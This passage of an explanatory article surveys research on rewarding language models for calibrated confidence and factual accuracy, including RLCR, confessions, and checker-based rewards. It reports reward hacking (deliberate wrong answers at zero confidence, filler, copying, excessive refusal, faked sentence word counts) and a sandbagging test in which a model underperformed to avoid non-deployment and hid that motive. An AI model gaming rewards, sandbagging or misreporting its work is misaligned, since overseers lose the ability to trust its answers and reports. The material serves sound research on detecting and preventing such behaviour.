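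The theory explains invented birthdays better than invented references. In a later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues note that most publications appear many times, on their authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so the theory gives no reason to expect many errors about them. Models still invent references. The article suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, which is a reason to look references up however the model is trained.

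Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the RLVR reward and most tests give no credit for that answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because some searches fail to settle the question.

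Ranking models by accuracy can favor a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive to guess affects a model even when they don't use the benchmark as a reward.

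Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold and to abstain otherwise. For an agent that has a 60% chance of being right, the sums are as follows.

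| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects a developer's choices. They tried a simple remedy for guessing on four leading models of late 2025, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who judged by accuracy would reject the remedy. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the remedy raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models also gained.

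The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error is therefore not sufficient if the model misjudges its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues changed only the questions and did not train the models. They also concede that users rarely state a threshold.

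### Rewarding accurate confidence

If the model reports its confidence with each answer, nobody has to fix a threshold in advance. A hospital can act on claims above 95% and a student on claims above 60%. The developer then needs to base the model's reward on a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined it with the usual reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

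R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer thus earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, the term (q − p)² penalizes misstating confidence in either direction. It is zero only when q equals p, and the expected reward is then p². Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of being right about the 30% fall in relapse.

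| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected RLCR reward | Expected reward for correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The plain correctness reward used in RLVR does not depend on the confidence the agent states, so training gives it no incentive to state its confidence accurately. Under RLCR, claiming certainty lowers the agent's reward by 0.16 on average.

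Under RLCR, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence accurately. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability as its confidence, the expected reward is p². This is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. A model that deliberately gave wrong answers with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it would get no reward.

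Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. The logarithmic score adds ln(q) to the reward for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. Accurate confidence is still the best policy for any given answer, and the expected reward at q = p is

p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, an honest attempt has an expected score of about −0.07. But the agent could write something that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and score ln(1) = 0. This deliberate error scores better than the honest attempt for every p below about 0.65. A larger bonus for correct answers would lower that threshold but never remove it, because the penalty for being right at low confidence has no limit and outweighs any fixed bonus when p is small enough. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough to keep deliberate errors from scoring better.

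Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, which produced perfect calibration and zero accuracy. When trained with the Brier score, it kept making real predictions and got 34.4% of them right, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

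### The RLCR experiment

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. Both necessary paragraphs were present for a third of the questions, one was missing for another third, and both were missing for the rest, so the model often had to answer on incomplete evidence. It wrote out its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence.

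The researchers trained a second copy of the model with ordinary RLVR on the same questions. They tested both copies on HotpotQA questions that included all the necessary paragraphs, and on six datasets that neither had trained on, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six unseen datasets | ECE, six unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
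| Untrained base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR made the model more accurate on HotpotQA, but on unseen datasets its calibration was worse than before training. The model stated confidence between 90% and 100% almost regardless of the question. RLCR reached about the same accuracy on HotpotQA and brought the calibration error close to zero.

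Damani and colleagues compared an external check on confidence with RLCR, which trains the model to estimate its own confidence. For the external check, they trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read a question and the RLVR model's full solution, then predict whether the answer was correct. On unseen datasets, both methods roughly halved RLVR's error, and RLCR's error was only 0.03 lower than the classifier's. RLCR had a clearer advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one, RLCR gave the correct one higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with about 58% for the classifier and 50% by chance. RLCR also needs one large model instead of two.

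The advantage did not hold when the researchers trained and tested on mathematics problems instead. RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, and the classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (78% against 67%). Unlike a citation verifier, the classifier saw only the question and the solution and could not open a source or run a calculation. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to estimate its own confidence at least about as well as an outside reader of the same text, but it doesn't compare training with a checker that consults new evidence.

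The result also doesn't show that the model used private information about its own state. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may carry over better because the same model solves the problem and judges the solution, and so can reuse its internal representations. But they also trained classifiers on HotpotQA solutions with and without RLCR's written analysis. Small classifiers did better with the analysis, while 7B classifiers did about equally well either way, so a capable separate model can apparently detect signs of a doubtful answer from the solution alone.

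The averages hide large differences between datasets. RLCR's ECE was 0.06 on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, where it got only 12% of answers right, it was far too confident, with an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right, it was not confident enough, with an ECE of 0.30. RLVR's ECE there was 0.09, but only because it is always about 95% sure, which looks well calibrated on easy questions. On SimpleQA, one version of the outside classifier had an ECE of 0.06 and another had 0.64. A hospital that knew only the average of 0.21 could not tell which of these cases its own questions resembled.

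Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to reflect. Instructing the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still achieved 0.09 when it wrote no analysis and its answers were about as short as the RLVR model's. RLCR also improved calibration in two other small models. On unseen datasets, ECE was 0.48 with RLVR and 0.20 with RLCR for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.29 and 0.17 for Qwen3-8B.

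Training can also have side effects that do not show up in the reward. In the mathematics experiment, Damani and colleagues first showed one version of the model 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis. This version had the best calibration on unseen datasets, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. A similar fault in an outside check would not have changed the model's answers.

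### Confidence rewards that a model can game

The logarithmic score is one of many confidence rewards that can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the general conditions for avoiding this. They consider any scheme that gives a reward of f(q) for a correct answer and g(q) for a wrong one.

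First, accurate confidence must maximize the expected reward, so a small change in q at q = p must not alter that reward. This requires p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p) = 0, where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the rewards for right and wrong answers change with confidence. Second, higher confidence must never reduce the reward for a right answer or increase the reward for a wrong one. Third, when confidence is almost zero, a right answer must earn at least as much reward as a wrong one.

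RLCR satisfies all of these conditions. At zero confidence, it gives a reward of 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty to try to improve calibration, a right answer at zero confidence gets −1 and a wrong one still gets 0. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so on hard questions the model gets more reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer at zero confidence.

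Tan and colleagues also found that the RLCR reward can be built from the threshold rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. Suppose the model is asked the same question under every threshold t from 0 to 1, and answers only when its stated confidence is above the threshold. Adding up the points and penalties, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold, gives exactly the RLCR reward. Other weights give other safe rewards, some of which penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Models trained with these tended to be more cautious. A developer of medical software might prefer such a reward.

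Tan and colleagues trained a 3B version of Qwen2.5 with several unsafe rewards to see whether models exploit them in practice. Accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed was as follows.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
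| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The models lost proportionally more accuracy on harder questions, as the theory predicts. Some gave answers such as "Unknown" with zero confidence. They were not lying, but they had stopped trying to answer questions that they could sometimes get right. Both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but lowered it by only about a point on the original HotpotQA questions. The 7B model that Damani and colleagues trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse on HotpotQA either. So an unsafe reward that appears harmless on one test may still fail on another.

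Removing the reward for correctness altogether is worse. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration across the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which earned it a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.00.

Even a reward with the right incentives can fail, because the training algorithm may never reach the behaviour that gets the most reward. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, studied a simple scheme that gives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and something in between for a safe fallback, such as abstaining or undoing a change. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, two standard algorithms soon learned to go there every time when the fallback was worth 0.4. When it was worth 0.1, one of them almost stopped using the square. These algorithms learn from differences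 between attempts, and a model that always falls back no longer produces any successes to learn from.

Arora and colleagues changed the quantity that training maximises. With c as the value of a fallback, their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(chance of avoiding an error)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so the model is still under pressure to solve the task. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on more than 70% of its attempts. With two small Qwen3 models, GracefulRL also solved more problems, with a lower error rate, than RLCR with a cut-off on stated confidence. RLCR still has the advantage of reporting its confidence as a number, so readers can choose their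 own cut-offs.

All these rewards depend on knowing which answers were right, and the experiments above used short tasks with definite outcomes, not the long work of a research agent. The rewards also teach the model to estimate its chance of being right, which is different from teaching it to admit that it never ran a calculation.

### Confessions

To address misreported work, researchers at OpenAI have trained models to produce a second output, called a confession, after the main answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presented the method as an early proof of concept. A confession lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, whether the answer met each one, and any uncertainties and judgement calls. In the drug review, one entry might read, "I should have recalculated the 30% from the patient data, but I took the figure from the abstract."

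A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer. An agent that cheated therefore loses no reward by admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where callers can report their own wrongdoing, collect a reward and keep the proceeds.

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be the easier way for a model to earn the reward for its confession, although they accept that a model could deceive the judge of its confession as well as the judge of its answer. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance. The trick earns more reward on average. Even if denying the trick would fool the confession judge 50% of the time, admitting it earns more reward on average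 if the judge recognises a true admission more than 50% of the time. This should not be hard, since the model can point to the line of code that contains the trick. The confession judge then has to verify only one fault, whereas the judge of the main answer has to search for every possible one.

The researchers tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. One user asked for a letter from a chef in which sentences of 12 and 18 words alternated. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. As training went on, the model learned more such tricks, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the main answers. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted the failures nearly 100% of the time. In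 its confession about the chef's letter, the model wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words and marked the objective as failed.

This is the strongest evidence for confessions because it shows the model gaming one reward while the other, with the same judge, continued to work. But the task suited the method because the fault was definite, anyone could check it once the model had named it in its confession, and the model had already noted in its private reasoning that the counts might not be exact.

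Gains are smaller across a wider range of misconduct. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-5-Thinking to confess and tested it in unfamiliar situations involving invented facts, ignored instructions, reward hacking and scheming. The model often confessed honestly when its main answer had lied or left out shortcomings, and training improved this modestly. In a later comparison using a somewhat better training run, Barak and colleagues found little change when the model had done nothing wrong, because it already rarely made false confessions. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misconduct as the reason for a failed objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether any had occurred.

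In one test, however, fewer of the model's confessions counted as full admissions after training. The test measured sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it gave wrong answers on purpose. Barak and colleagues read the confessions and found mostly borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but omitted the part more important to an overseer, that it had done so to stay below 50%.

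Confessions also work less well when the model is confused than when it has knowingly done wrong. If a faulty PDF tool gave the agent 30% where the trial report had 13%, the agent would have no evidence of a fault to confess, and would honestly report that the figure matched the source. Comparing the figure with the original document would catch the error whether or not the agent was sincere.

Researchers don't yet know how much a model gains from reporting on itself. While it writes a confession, it can draw on the internal activity behind its answer, including anything it never put into words. Barak and colleagues think this may help, but they have not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately to its own actions than to another model's recorded actions. In many of their tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning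 did better than one that read its confession. However, confessions still work when the model writes no reasoning.

There is some evidence that training a model to admit one kind of fault can lead it to admit others. *Split Personality Training* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. In adversarial tests, the models then also admitted to hidden objectives, which the training had not covered. The paper's own method trains honest reporting into a small set of additional parameters that are switched off while the model writes its main answer. This training cannot harm the model's ordinary work, as it could if confessions and answers shared the same parameters, but it also does not make the main answer more honest.

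A confession also follows a fixed form, and Barak and colleagues warn that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked but reveal nothing else. The agent that left out the 600-patient trial could truthfully report that it had cited a source for every claim. To learn about the omission, the hospital might have to ask whether the agent had found any evidence against its conclusion.

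## The case for combining them by training on the checker's verdicts

A checker that blocks a model's unsupported claims also records which claims passed and which failed. On a third view, developers should train the model on these verdicts, so they don't have to choose between checking and training. The checker grades the model's practice answers, and the trained model makes fewer claims that have to be blocked. This would also allow training on tasks without known answers, which calibration rewards such as RLCR can't use. For example, a drug review has no answer key, but a checker can compare its claims with published evidence.

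### Turning a checker into a reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this method to make long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, more accurate. The model first imitated its own best-scoring answers to about 3,000 questions, then practised on about 4,000 more. Each round of practice had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to the same question, reasoning in writing before each one.
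2. VeriScore, an existing claim checker, splits each answer into claims and checks them against Google search results.
3. A formula turns the counts of claims into a reward for each answer.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the four answers from the reward of each. It then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

VeriScore originally took about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for training. Chen and colleagues ran its operations in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. The checker used 32 high-end processors, as many as the training itself.

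For an answer in the right format, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

Here T is the number of claims and F the number that the search results support. The first term is precision, the share of claims with support, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ.

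Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on six sets of questions. They used the original VeriScore, which follows the same procedure with different models, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was better than the untrained model's.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
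| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main model was trained for precision and relevance, with no weight on detail. It wrote about half as many unsupported claims as before, so a gate would have about half as many to block, as supporters of the third view expect. Roughly 11 unsupported claims per answer remained. No people checked the results, partly because checking a long answer by hand costs an estimated $4.

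A checker can also reward a model for finding the right source. In *AttriCite*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one citation from each of several hundred passages in computer science papers and trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to find the missing paper. The model could search a scholarly index and inspect the results, but it had to choose a paper that its searches had returned, so it could not invent a reference. It earned a reward of 1 for choosing the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise.

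After training on only 350 passages, the model found the right paper for 59.8% of 299 new passages, up from 49.4%. On biomedical passages, which it had not trained on, it improved from 42.9% to 54.1%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results 68% of the time, up from 59%, while the model's choice among the results improved less. A larger open model, Gemma 4 31B, did better without this training, at 72.0%.

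This reward is hard to cheat because a program compares the chosen paper with a single recorded answer. But a match doesn't establish that the paper supports the claim, because authors sometimes cite papers that don't back their claims. Another paper may also support the claim better than the recorded one. Choi and colleagues leave judging support to a separate check.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) use verdicts as labels instead of rewards. VeriScore checks each step of a model's written reasoning, and a program marks the step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then revises the final answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps. The model learns by imitation to produce the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer together. The average score across five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B. This score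 combines precision with the number of supported claims.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues also used VeriScore as a reward. Llama-3.1-8B improved to 68.0, while Qwen3-8B fell to 65.2. Their labels may therefore be a better use of VeriScore's verdicts than the reward was. But VeriScore also graded the final answers, so the comparison can't show whether the models learned anything that VeriScore doesn't measure.

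### Higher scores for worse answers

In Chen and colleagues' results, the reward that produced the highest precision also produced the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. Early in their work, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The drug review shows how this can happen. Suppose the first draft makes ten claims, and the sources support seven. The table lists scores for that draft and three revisions under plain precision, the precision term F/(T + 1), and a stricter reward that is 1 only if every claim has support.

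| Version of the review | Supported claims | Precision | F/(T + 1) | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.64 | 0 |
| First draft plus ten true statements about the disease in general | 17 of 20 | 85% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Five sentences copied from a paper's description of its methods | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.83 | 1 |
| Two claims: the drug is a tablet, and researchers have tested it | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.67 | 1 |

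Every revision raises precision, but none gives the hospital new information about whether the drug prevents relapse, and the last two omit the question. Researchers have found all three patterns in models trained on a checker's verdicts.

#### Filler

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained the same base model with each of five methods for improving factual accuracy, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They define filler as supported claims that do not address the question, and found it in about two fifths of the long biographies. One model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, wrote that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term.

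That answer came from a training run without the relevance term, but adding the term would not have changed much. With the published weight, relevance adds at most 0.1 to the reward. A biography that stays on the subject and has support for 12 of its 30 claims, close to the untrained model's average, scores 12/31 = 0.39 for precision and at most 0.49 in total. The garden answer still scores almost twice that. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the relevance term, the reward still rose with the number of filler claims, and the term made no measurable difference to the results.

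Training did not create all of this filler, however. When an LLM removed irrelevant claims from the biographies, precision fell from 35.1% to 28.3% for the untrained model and from 34.2% to 30.1% for the model trained with the reward by Chen and colleagues. The LLM probably removed too much, since two people who checked a sample confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" verdicts in the cases where they agreed with each other. The evidence that the reward favors filler is stronger than the evidence that training greatly increased it.

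None of the five methods clearly improved on the untrained model in this comparison, apart from one very small gain on biographies after filler was removed. This does not refute the results of Chen and colleagues, because Amatya and colleagues could run only about a tenth of the published training for that method. In the full training, the relevance term raised the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred from 43.5% to 54.4%. A judge comparing whole answers can penalize one that fails to address the question, but it is less likely to detect a few unnecessary sentences in a good answer.

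#### Copying

When the evidence is a set of retrieved passages, a model can raise its score by repeating them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages. Suppose the passages support a share a of the sentences a model writes itself and a share c of those it copies. If it copies a share ρ of its sentences, the reward is

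R = a + ρ × (c − a)

Copied sentences almost always have support, so their support rate, c, is higher than a, the rate for sentences the model writes itself. Copying more therefore raises the reward even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable. In one collection of answers, human annotators marked 12.2% of the models' own sentences as unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. At those rates, raising the copied share from 40% to 70% increases the reward from 0.92 to 0.95.

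Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the reward. They also tried two common defences. One penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the other penalises copying directly. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. "Empty" sentences are ones that the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

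| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With penalty for change | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

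Copying is not dishonest in itself, and a hospital might welcome exact quotations from a trial report. But this model's answers shrank to 14 words and contained fewer of the expected facts, while its reward came close to the maximum. The penalty stopped the copying, but the model then refused to answer most questions.

Pham and colleagues had more success with a reward that credits only sentences the model writes itself. A sentence earns credit if it passes three tests: less than half of it consists of copied runs of five or more words, the checker does not accept it from the question alone, and the passages support it. The training algorithm compares each sentence with all the others in eight sampled answers. The usual algorithm rewards or punishes a whole answer, so it can reinforce a copied sentence that appears in a good answer. In samples from the untrained models, that algorithm would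 have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences it affected, only slightly less than the 75.5% of well-supported original ones.

Across four models and five sets of questions, the new reward cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, according to a judge that took no part in training. The models also wrote a median of 46% more supported sentences of their own. People who checked one model's answers found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. The models did not learn to copy just under the limit, since fewer of their own sentences fell slightly below it than before training.

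This is the best evidence that a more careful reward can prevent one kind of cheating. But the copying test compares only words, so a close paraphrase counts as original. The trained models also refused less often, even when the passages did not contain the answer, and there the judge rated the untrained model's refusal higher. An agent that refused less often in the same way could be more reliable when the trials settle a question but less honest when they don't.

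#### Brevity

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the strict kind of reward. An answer earned 1 if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for garbled or thin answers. Such a reward strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with 20 claims earns the reward 12% of the time, compared with 59% for an answer with five.

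The results for Qwen3-4B before and after training were as follows. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share with support.

| Test | Answers with no unsupported claim | Claims per answer | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 47.1%, then 79.4% | 8.5, then 4.2 | 83.6%, then 93.1% | 7.1, then 3.9 |
| Biographies | 5.0%, then 44.2% | 16.6, then 8.0 | 28.7%, then 75.7% | 4.8, then 6.1 |
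| Other open questions | 38.0%, then 73.0% | 22.6, then 14.7 | 89.9%, then 97.3% | 20.3, then 14.3 |

The model improved on biographies, making far fewer unsupported claims and slightly more supported ones. But when answering questions about a document, it left out nearly half of the correct information it used to give. The first column also overstates the progress on biographies, because the trained model refused about 30% of those questions and the test counts a refusal as an answer with no errors.

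Wang and colleagues describe overly brief answers as reward hacking and tried two more ways to prevent them. Rewarding the model for making as many claims as before lengthened its answers but produced the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. They also rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the untrained model's, but this did not lengthen answers much. They suspect the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the long ones contained so many errors.

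Refusals can raise a score even more misleadingly. Amatya and colleagues tested a published model trained with KnowRL, a method whose reward includes 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores 3p − 1 points on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. On 500 difficult questions, the model's refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy score still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the published measure excludes refusals.

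It is honest to refuse to answer a question one would probably get wrong. But a reward based only on the claims in an answer can't be used to tell justified caution from the omission of inconvenient evidence, which is a problem for the hospital. A review that leaves out the 600-patient trial gets the same reward as one written when no such trial exists.

### Training with a stronger verifier

A more accurate checker should at least be harder to fool. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer. An LLM called the verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric covers more than whether the evidence supports the answer's claims. For example, it might require a drug review to mention side effects.

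The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, changing only the verifier, which was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers but took no part in training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

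At regular intervals during training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the model had just begun to get credit for.

| Verifier used in training | Rejected new credits, medicine | Rejected new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

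With the weak verifier, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors, the model lost a quarter of its gains in the second half of training. With the strong verifier, it kept improving until the end.

The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these errors, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. For example, if a criterion required the review to report the 30% fall and mention that it applied only to a subgroup, either verifier might give credit for the 30% alone.

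A better verifier also could not correct flaws in the rubric itself. In the medical experiment with the strong verifier, the three models on the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

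The probable reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% rewarded correctness or avoiding faults. Answers grew longer during training and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would prevent this, so the explanation rests on a correlation. Still, it fits the opposite result from Wang and colleagues, whose reward punished every unsupported claim and made answers shorter.

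### Keeping one checker out of training

In that experiment, the training reward from the weak verifier was highest at or near the end of training, so it gave the developers no reason to stop earlier. The panel's score peaked much sooner. A developer can therefore train on one checker and hold back another to audit the results, stopping or rejecting the training when their scores diverge.

Each set of grades takes three calls to leading models, which is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal that needs no outside grader. They gave the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrank while the model was really improving and stopped shrinking around when the panel's score peaked.

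An auditor can reveal that a model has learned one checker's peculiarities, but a second checker may share the first one's blind spots. Pham and colleagues found that two checkers kept out of training also accepted copied sentences more often than original ones. Any checker that tests only whether a statement is supported will accept a true statement about garden designers. The panel members changed their verdict when they judged without the rubric, so an audit needs a different question as well as a different model. For a drug review, the question could be whether the answer leaves out a relevant trial.

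Disagreement between checkers does not prove cheating either. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, although many of the claims had support elsewhere on the web. The models' ranking also changed. VeriScore also wrongly rejects some claims. In a sample where two people agreed about the evidence, they confirmed 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of its rejections. A reward based on those verdicts sometimes penalizes a model for claims that the evidence supports.

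The auditor also loses value if developers keep using it to choose between models. Choi and colleagues picked the best of 22 saved versions of their model on 60 validation passages. They based their claims on a separate test set because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. A developer who tries many rewards and keeps the one the auditor scores highest also selects for the auditor's errors, even if no model trains on its verdicts.

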